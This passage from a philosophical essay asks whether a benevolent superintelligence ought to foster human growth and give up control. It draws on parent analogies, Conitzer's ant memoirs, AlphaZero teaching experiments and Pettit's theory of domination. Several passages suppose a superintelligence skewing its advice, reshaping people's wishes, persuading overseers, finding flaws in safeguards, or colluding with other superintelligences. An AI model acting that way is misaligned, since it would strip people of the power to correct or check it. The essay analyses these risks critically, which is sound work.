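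Yudkowsky's own suggestion comes from the law. Judges follow precedent partly so that people can predict what courts will do and plan around it. Gravity is also predictable because it makes no exceptions, so engineers can learn how it works and build wings instead of praying for an aeroplane to be spared. A superintelligence could likewise give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to use, and otherwise not interfere. One reader replied that rules good enough for people might be too complicated for them to understand. Yudkowsky answered that judging is complicated too, but people can predict judges fairly easily because people and judges think in similar ways. People could easily live with a rule that no child can drown, even though it would be hard to enforce.

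Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels that superintelligent Minds run for the benefit of its citizens. The citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health. When they want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it rather than leaving them to work out how to get it. Banks writes that the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless". Yudkowsky thinks the biggest problem is that the Minds have become the main characters in everyone's story. He makes the same complaint about Lewis's Narnia books, where the lion Aslan defeats the witch and the four children who are supposed to be the heroes are "just along for the ride". This fault is surprising in Lewis, who wrote about love working toward its own abdication.

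Being outclassed isn't always a loss. A village doctor needn't despair that there is a better doctor in Zurich, though she might if that doctor saw all her patients first. People still enjoy chess, even though computers have long been able to beat them. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured it. The loss is greatest in activities where much of the point is doing them oneself, such as bringing up a child or governing a town. A benevolent superintelligence could do the cancer research and leave governing the town to its residents.

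Another danger is that people would forget how to do things, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls enfeeblement in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimates that the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, because knowledge survived only if the next generation learned it. If machines can both store and use knowledge, a student has less reason to spend ten years learning surgery, and after a few generations there may be nobody left to teach it.

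People could become enfeebled through sensible decisions. Each student who decides not to learn surgery loses little, and the patients she would have treated may do better with a machine. Russell therefore looks to culture for the remedy, and hopes that people will come to value ability and autonomy over comfort. But carers also influence what people bother to learn, as the Turkish pupils with the two mathematics tutors showed. A superintelligence that cared about people's growth could explain its methods to anyone curious, and could warn people while there were still enough surgeons to train new ones.

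### Where a superintelligence differs from a parent

A child whose parents teach him very little still gets taller, stronger and better at reasoning, and everyone knows roughly where he will end up. Humanity has no such built-in course of development. People in the year 1000 had much the same brains as people today, and the growth since then has mostly been in knowledge and institutions. This weakens the demand for autonomy-promoting care in one respect, because a superintelligence that left people with ordinary human minds wouldn't have stunted them the way a parent can stunt a child. It doesn't affect the reasons for letting people learn and decide. It also means that humanity lacks a safeguard children have, since a son usually outgrows an overbearing father whether or not the father likes it.

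A mother who forbids her daughter to go to a party can remember being a child and how it felt to stay at home. A superintelligence has no such memories. It may have read everything people have written on the subject and be able to predict the daughter's reactions better than her mother can, but it may still not know what matters in her life. The less sure a carer is of that, the more it should rely on the dependent's own judgement, so the case for promoting the dependent's autonomy is stronger when the carer is a superintelligence. However, one way of persuading the carer becomes weaker. A human guardian can ask himself whether he would accept the ward's life in place of his own, but a machine might have no comparable life to give up.

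Boran quotes Hinton's remark that you can fire an assistant but "can't fire your mother". That is true of a baby, but an adult can move away and cut off contact, and parents eventually die. Much of the case for teaching children to be independent rests on the years they will live without their parents. A superintelligence that never leaves would remove those years, and this weakens the demand to promote autonomy more than any other difference between it and a parent. The remaining reasons to promote autonomy are the value of running one's own life and the chance that the machine will break down or change its aims.

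Courts, teachers and grandparents watch over how parents treat their children. Perhaps only other superintelligences could do this for a superintelligence, and TMTPost reports that Hinton would rely on good AI mothers to restrain a rogue one. People would then depend on a group of guardians to supervise each other, which was also a weakness of the UN's Trusteeship Council. The lack of outside checks strengthens the demand that the carer give up control, though mainly for reasons of respect. Giving up control would also reveal more about the motives of a machine that nobody could compel than leaving Somaliland under a deadline revealed about Italy's, but only if the machine couldn't easily take control back.

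Parents influence what their children want, but with limited control. A child who hears medicine praised for ten years may still become a musician. Hinton expects AI to become much better than people at persuasion, and a superintelligence might be able to make people want nearly anything. If so, it could make almost any arrangement welcome, and a ward's contentment would no longer be even weak evidence in her guardian's favour. A fair trial of the arrangement wouldn't help much either, because the carer could decide in advance how she would feel about it. Benevolence would therefore demand more of a superintelligence than of a parent. The superintelligence would have to influence people's wishes only by giving them reasons they could examine and reject, and, as in Ruth's case, it should answer to the values they held before it arrived.

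Finally, most people are already adults, so Locke's ground for parental authority doesn't apply to them. On his account, a superintelligence shouldn't take parental authority over competent adults at all, so it has none to give up. This strengthens the demand considerably, though the reason is again respect rather than benevolence.

Locke's test is whether a person can understand the rules she lives under, and she can pass it however clever anybody else is, so a defender of the machine can't justify treating adults as small children by pointing to its greater intelligence. The danger is that a superintelligence could remake the world until nobody understood how it worked, and then truthfully say that people weren't fit to run their own affairs. The guardian did something similar by leaving his ward unable to read. Yudkowsky's stable and understandable rules would prevent this, since people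 living under them would still be adults in Locke's sense.

### Humans in the service of ants

All these comparisons involve a parent and child of the same species. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a much wider gap between carer and dependent. He supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve their interests, and writes seven short memoirs by those humans. The humans are meant to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, not simply what humans think is good for ants.

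In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but never study anything, so they are helpless when a disease kills the colonies. In the second, humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they farm the animals and release them next to the ants to spear them. Later humans learn about a deadly fungus but may take only actions that an ant would recognise, such as turning an infected ant away from the colony. Many colonies die, although the humans could have developed a treatment.

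In the fourth memoir, humans may only give the ants information, which is very close to Mayeroff's rule of informing adults and letting them decide. The humans manage to tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain infection, and the ants die. The rule works only for a dependent who can understand what is on offer. People can often do this without knowing how it works. A patient who knows nothing about anaesthetics can still agree to one, because she understands that she will sleep while a surgeon takes out her appendix. A superintelligence could often explain the result of a treatment even if nobody could follow the mechanism.

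The sixth memoir comes nearest to depicting lasting devotion. Humans have covered Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy, all to keep the ants safe. They watch for new diseases, have begun to deal with meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun changes. The Ant Hill is sacred, so nobody may alter it or take the ants into space. The ants know nothing of this. They are as safe as Hinton's baby could ever be, and will live in the same kind of hill for as long as the humans can manage it. Conitzer thinks some readers might accept this arrangement, but wonders whether the ants would have liked to see other planets, even if that meant living in slightly different hills.

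In the last memoir, humans use a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences to try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. On its advice, engineers accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that these ants can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature. The new Paul raised the same difficulty after taking his tablet. If the Council maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

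Devotion on this scale would also take up the carer's whole existence. Hinton wants an AI that cares more about people than about itself, and Conitzer deliberately leaves aside whether it ought to have a life of its own. A superintelligence with no interests would lose nothing by this. But if it does have interests, people who built it to ignore them would be treating it much as the guardian treated his ward, and its willingness to serve would be poor evidence that they had not wronged it.

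The problem may be easier with people than the ant example suggests. Conitzer assumes that the weaker party's minds stay roughly as they are, and he accepts that many researchers may have a smaller gap in mind, in which people could still contribute usefully to decisions with effort and help. Unlike the ants with the Council, people could ask the superintelligence what it was planning and tell it to stop, if it listened. It could describe another planet to them, take a few volunteers there for a month, and bring back anyone who preferred their old home.

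## Whether the argument needs humanity to reach parity

A genuinely benevolent carer can have several aims that are less demanding than raising a dependent to its own level. If benevolence required parity, nothing a superintelligence did for people would count as benevolent unless it made them its equals. Taking volunteers to another planet, for example, would not count, because they would come back knowing more but still be far less capable than the superintelligence.

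### What people could reach

Imagine a coastal town that relies on a superintelligence to run its water supply, hospital and flood defences. The machine will always do these jobs better than the residents could.

The residents could still learn to manage without it. If the town's engineers ran the waterworks themselves for one week a year, they would cope if the machine stopped, just as a piano pupil can play without a teacher who is better than she is. London and Heidari note that the World Health Organization expects assistive technology to maintain or improve a person's functioning and independence. A pump that local people can repair does this, whoever designed it. But if a hostile superintelligence attacked the hospital's computers, the residents would probably need another superintelligence to defend them.

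They could also direct their own lives. Suppose the town can afford either a new harbour or a theatre. The machine predicts what each would cost and how many people would use it, and the residents vote for the theatre. They can know which they would rather have without being able to check the machine's calculations. But they have to trust its figures, because a machine that skewed them could make the choice for the town without anyone noticing. People have the same problem with human experts, but a superintelligence would be much harder to catch.

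A capability threshold doesn't rise as the carer becomes more capable, so the machine's ability doesn't keep any resident from learning to read or seeing a doctor. Control over one's political environment, which is also on Nussbaum's list, is less secure, because a vote for the theatre is worth little if the machine can set aside the result.

That leaves freedom from domination. Suppose the machine could cut off the water of anyone who criticised it, but never would. The residents live as they like, but only because it lets them. Philosophers disagree about whether the residents could be free without power comparable to the machine's.

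| Target | Possible while the machine stays far more capable? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Managing without the carer | Mostly | Engineers can run the waterworks |
| Directing one's own life | Yes, if the advice is honest | Residents choose the theatre |
| Capability threshold | Yes, apart from secure political control | Everyone can read and see a doctor |
| Freedom from domination | Disputed | Nobody can cut off a critic's water |
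| Parity | No, by definition | Residents run the flood defences as well as the machine does |

### The attainability objection

A critic may say that the comparison with parents fails because children eventually become their parents' equals, whereas humanity will never become the equal of a superintelligence.

1. Parents and teachers aim at independence because children and pupils can reach it.
2. A carer is not at fault for failing to bring a dependent to a state that the dependent can't reach.
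3. Humans can't come close to the abilities of a superintelligence.
4. So a superintelligence is not at fault if it never brings humans to independence.

Premise 1 is roughly right. Kittay doesn't aim to make Sesha independent, and nobody thinks she should. Premise 2 is also hard to deny, and it is already part of the revised principle about dependents who will never become independent.

The critic's argument moves from parity in premise 3 to independence in the conclusion. To justify that step, the critic has to add that people can't be independent of a carer unless they match its abilities. The engineers at the waterworks are a counterexample, and so is every adult who manages well without the help of a cleverer parent. The premises imply only that a superintelligence is not at fault if it never brings humans to parity. It could still be at fault for leaving the engineers untrained or for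 making the town's decisions itself.

The critic can also object that parents want more than a daughter who copes. They look forward to her arguing with them as an equal, and Lewis's good teacher wants his pupils to become his rivals. If equality is the point of growth, then growth that always stops far below the carer's level may seem pointless. Worse, a carer who keeps promising equality may be like the teacher Rancière criticizes, who always stays one explanation ahead of his pupils.

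### Growth without an end point

Growth can be worth having even if it never brings anyone level with the carer. The Elo system, which chess players use to rate themselves, makes this easy to see. A player rated d points below her opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Suppose a grandmaster is 800 points weaker than a machine, and gains 50 points by studying with it. She used to score about 1 point in every 100 games against the machine, and can now expect 1.3. Against an old rival who used to be her equal, she can now expect 57 points in 100 games instead of 50. She also sees things in her own games that she used to miss, which is worth something even if her rival has studied just as hard.

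Dewey held that education has no end beyond itself, since what a person gains by growing is largely the ability to grow further. A common objection is that a burglar can also grow, by getting better at burglary. So growth needs some standard besides more growth. The person's own considered goals, together with the threshold, can provide one that doesn't depend on what the carer can do.

A more serious difficulty is that if growth has no end point, a carer who likes being in charge never has to hand over control, because there is always more to learn. The same reasoning could justify indefinite colonial rule. The remedy is to tie the transfer of control to particular levels of skill rather than to the end of all growth. A learner driver gets her licence when she can drive safely, although she may go on improving for thirty years and will never be a racing driver. Likewise, the town should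 get its waterworks back when its engineers can run them, even if the machine could still teach them more.

So this reply rescues growth as an aim, but only for a carer who gives up control along the way.

### A limit the carer could remove

Premise 3 may also be false. People as they are now can't match a superintelligence, but it might be able to improve their memory or reasoning. A carer that could do this and didn't would be maintaining a limit, as Martin did when he kept quiet about the tablet, and it couldn't excuse itself by saying that people already had that limit.

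The critic can answer that someone changed enough to match a superintelligence would no longer be the person the carer set out to help. This worry is much stronger here than it was for Paul, who only had to gain ordinary human abilities. It is a good reason for people to refuse an enormous change, but a poor reason for never mentioning a small one. A woman whose memory improved by a tenth would plainly still be herself, and she could stop there or ask for another tenth the following year. Nobody knows how far people could go in such steps, so premise 3 is less certain than it looks.

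It isn't always wrong for a carer to leave a gap in place, either. The revised principle applies only if people would welcome the growth after a fair trial and wouldn't have to give up much else of value for it. Many people might try a better memory for a month and decide they preferred being able to forget things.

The gap between people and a superintelligence also depends on how fast the machine improves. If people improved by a tenth each year while the machine doubled its abilities, they would fall further behind however generously it helped them. But the machine could hold back its own growth or give up some of its power. A father playing chess with his small daughter does something similar when he makes the game even by playing without his queen, long before she plays as well as he does. Such restraint would not make people as clever as the machine, but it might matter more for their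 freedom than matching its intelligence would.

### Whether the gap is one of kind

Whether people could ever close the gap depends partly on whether a superintelligence would only think better than they do or could think things they never could. The British physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. He starts from the idea that any general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that another one can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same instructions. On this view, no mind could surpass ours in the way that ours surpass those of other animals, because a superintelligence could only be faster and remember more, and people can build tools that add to their own speed and memory.

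A weak point in the argument is its step from following a program to understanding it. The American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules for shuffling the symbols. He could do this for years without learning a word of Chinese. Deutsch can reply that people needn't absorb an explanation in the form a machine uses. They can look for a better one, as students now learn calculus from textbooks far clearer than anything Newton wrote. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that there is always an explanation simple enough for people to understand.

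The philosopher Colin McGinn defends the opposite view in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping it. Evolution produced our brains as it did those of rats and monkeys, so he sees no reason to expect that ours can grasp everything. His example is the link between brain and consciousness. We observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through our senses, and he thinks neither could give us the concept that connects them.

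At Starmus, Hinton in effect took McGinn's side. According to ABC Color, he warned that machines may come to understand things our brains can't, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long used a similar example of a maze in which a rat would have to turn at every prime number.

The comparison with rats is less convincing than it sounds, because a rat can't ask what a number is, draw rows of dots or read what earlier rats worked out. People once had no idea of prime numbers either, and a ten-year-old can now learn about them in an afternoon. But Deutsch's supporters should take seriously the fact that rats don't notice anything missing. If there were ideas we couldn't understand, we probably wouldn't notice either, because an impossible problem looks much like a very hard one to someone who hasn't solved it.

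The dispute matters less to the argument than it may seem, because neither view implies that people will reach parity soon. Even if Deutsch is right, someone who needs forty years to follow what a machine works out in an afternoon is hardly its equal when a town has to decide within a week. If McGinn is right, people still have plenty to learn before they reach the limits of what they can understand.

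If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence can never truthfully tell people that they have learned all they can, whereas if McGinn is right, it sometimes can. In that case, people would have no good way to check, and a carer who wanted to keep them ignorant could make the claim falsely. A carer who makes it should therefore have to show that it tried to explain.

### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

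Chess offers a rare chance to test whether people can learn from a machine that far surpasses them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. This suggests that its understanding overlaps with ours, but leaves open whether people could learn the rest.

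Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the rest. They treated a concept as a direction in the program's internal activity, which they wrote as a list of numbers, v. At each step of a line of play, the program's activity is another such list, z. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v · z, a score for how strongly the concept is present. The researchers compared the line AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

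v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step. They reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if it was teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because patterns from AlphaZero's games described them no better than patterns from human games did.

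Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

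| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward to tempt Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster got none of the four puzzles on this concept right at first, and two of the four new ones after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

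The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment was small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The players may have learned only to look for stranger moves, although people at this level do that anyway. The researchers also selected concepts that could be taught to another machine, so the scores don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

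One player found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept, because he valued winning back material over gaining space. Others mentioned the right move in their notes but chose a different one. The earlier version of the paper adds that people can learn the ideas a machine finds by using its computing capacity, though they can't acquire the capacity itself.

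The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero but remained weaker players than it. They learned through a method that researchers had built for that purpose. AlphaZero had played better than any human for years without deliberately teaching anyone, so a carer can be excellent at a task and still teach its dependents nothing unless someone makes teaching part of its job.

### Why kindness doesn't make people free

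The grandmasters don't need to match AlphaZero to be free, because it has no power over them outside chess, but a superintelligence might have power over people's lives more broadly. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines interfering with a person as removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of her options, or credibly threatening to do so. Someone who can interfere with her more or less at will dominates her.

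His example is an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak freely at election time. She speaks only with his permission, which he could withdraw. Being nicer wouldn't help, because he would still decide whether to go on being nice. In Persuasion, Pettit makes the point with the American colonies. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a hated tax, but declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes. The colonists objected to Parliament having that power over them, even when it treated them kindly.

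Pettit calls the freedom he means "independency" rather than "independence", because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency. A free person can rely on bakers, doctors and machines for nearly everything, but she must not depend on another's will. Not every superior ability in others counts against her freedom, either. In another of his examples, lifesavers would dominate the people on their beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, but not just by being better swimmers.

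In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this to a superintelligence that wishes people well. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Even if the machine never wanted to harm anyone, people's survival would depend on what it wanted, and they would have good reason to flatter it in case it changed its mind. He concludes that freedom requires "equality of a certain sort".

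### Limits on the carer

Equality of that sort need not mean equal ability. Citizens are far weaker than their government, and most are weaker than a large employer, but a law can stop the employer from firing them for their opinions. By Pettit's test, people are secure enough if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power. They don't need to be equally rich, and they need protection only in the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing their own affairs. A machine could therefore beat everyone at chess without dominating anyone, as long as it couldn't interfere with these liberties.

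A person can let someone interfere with her and stay free, as long as it happens on her terms. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) recounts Pettit's case of a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. When the friend makes him wait, the friend is following the man's own instructions. The coastal town could likewise authorise a superintelligence to close the beach in a storm and remain free, provided that the town could withdraw the authority.

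Such limits would have to hold whatever the machine wanted. Simpson notes that Pettit doesn't count a check inside the stronger party's own mind unless it disables him as a phobia would. Hinton's motherly superintelligence, as he describes it, would not meet this standard, because it could drop its concern for people but wouldn't want to. It might meet the standard if its concern made it unable to act against them, as some people are unable to pick up a spider.

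Sparrow doubts such built-in limits for three reasons. A machine that can't want certain things may not be an agent. People probably couldn't impose such limits on a superintelligence. And if they did, they might make a mistaken idea of their interests permanent. The first reason is the weakest because, as Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God*, a decent person can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks her less of an agent for it. The other two are serious, and the last gets worse as the limit gets stronger, because people couldn't correct a mistake in a limit they can't remove.

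### Whether only comparable power would do

One objection to relying on limits is that nobody may be able to enforce them against a superintelligence. Sparrow says a government's power has to be "hostage to reason", which means that it must justify itself to citizens, who can stop it if they aren't persuaded and can overthrow it as a final check. Limits can fail even when the party they bind is no cleverer than those who set them, as when South Africa ignored the International Court of Justice over Namibia. A superintelligence might also persuade any overseer, find a flaw in any safeguard, or help to design the rules meant to bind it. If so, the limits would last only as long as it chose to respect them, and people would still depend on its goodwill.

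This is a strong argument, but comparable power wouldn't fully answer it either. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, all of whom happen to be kind. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. He argues that the slave is still unfree, since he has reason to keep on good terms with them all. The same is true of anyone who lives among other people, because they could combine against him. So if freedom requires that nobody *could* combine to interfere, an ordinary citizen doesn't have it now, and wouldn't get it if humanity became as powerful as a superintelligence.

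Pettit answers that a group has power over someone only if it exists as a group that can act and knows that it can. People who might one day join forces make domination possible, which is worth worrying about in proportion to its likelihood, but they don't yet dominate anyone. This seems right about neighbours. It also suggests protecting the town by dividing control among three superintelligences so that none could interfere alone. But the three might discover within seconds that they would back each other, and the residents would then be dominated.

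Pettit's distinction also helps the case for limits. A machine that can cut off the water today dominates the town, while one that has no access to the pumps but might gain it someday doesn't, although it may be dangerous. Limits can therefore make people freer even if they aren't certain to last forever, as long as they work now and people have some evidence that they do.

Luck, by contrast, accepts some domination. He imagines a future in which people, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack any civilisation in the galaxy that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. They succeed unless their own superintelligence is able to act against them, in which case it stops them. He argues that the second outcome is better, so people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping them when that is right. In support, he cites Gheaus, who holds that removing all of parents'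 power to dominate their children would also remove much of what makes family life good.

The galaxy example shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters, but not that one machine should both hold the power to stop people and decide when to use it. We want the police to be able to stop a criminal, but we don't let them judge him. Adults are also not vulnerable in the way children are, as Luck himself says, so an arrangement that suits a family may not suit a town.

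Lasting limits on the machine could in principle make people free without parity, because people are free if it can't interfere with them at will, whether or not they are as clever as it is. In practice, nobody yet knows how to bind a machine that can outthink everyone who checks it. People have a better chance of binding it before it becomes that capable, and Hinton said at Starmus that he doesn't think much time is left to act while we still understand these systems.

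### The versions that need parity

The weaker argument holds that a benevolent carer has reason to promote growth and give up the control that growth requires. This doesn't require parity. It requires waterworks that people can run and decisions that they make themselves, and both are possible alongside a machine that is better at everything. The capability version doesn't require parity either, as long as something protects people's political control.

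One version of the argument does need parity. Lewis's teacher hopes his pupils will become his critics and rivals. If the carer's final aim is for its dependents to become its rivals, people would have to come close to it in ability. They could become its critics more easily, since a critic needn't be an equal, just as a passenger can see that the pilot has landed at the wrong airport without being able to fly the plane.

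If lasting limits on a superintelligence are impossible, the version of the argument that requires freedom from domination also requires people to have comparable power. It might then require near parity in ability as well, because a superintelligence could use its greater ability to gain power. In that case the attainability objection has some force. If people can't come near the machine in ability and nothing can bind it, no amount of good care will make them free, and it would be unfair to blame the carer for that.

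But somebody else might be to blame. Pettit observes that people can be dominated, and have a just complaint, even if nobody has wronged them. Their complaint may be against whoever could have arranged things differently. A superintelligence could wish people well, teach them everything they wanted to learn and still dominate them just by existing. Sparrow would blame the people who built it, and he thinks developers should stop before they build one.
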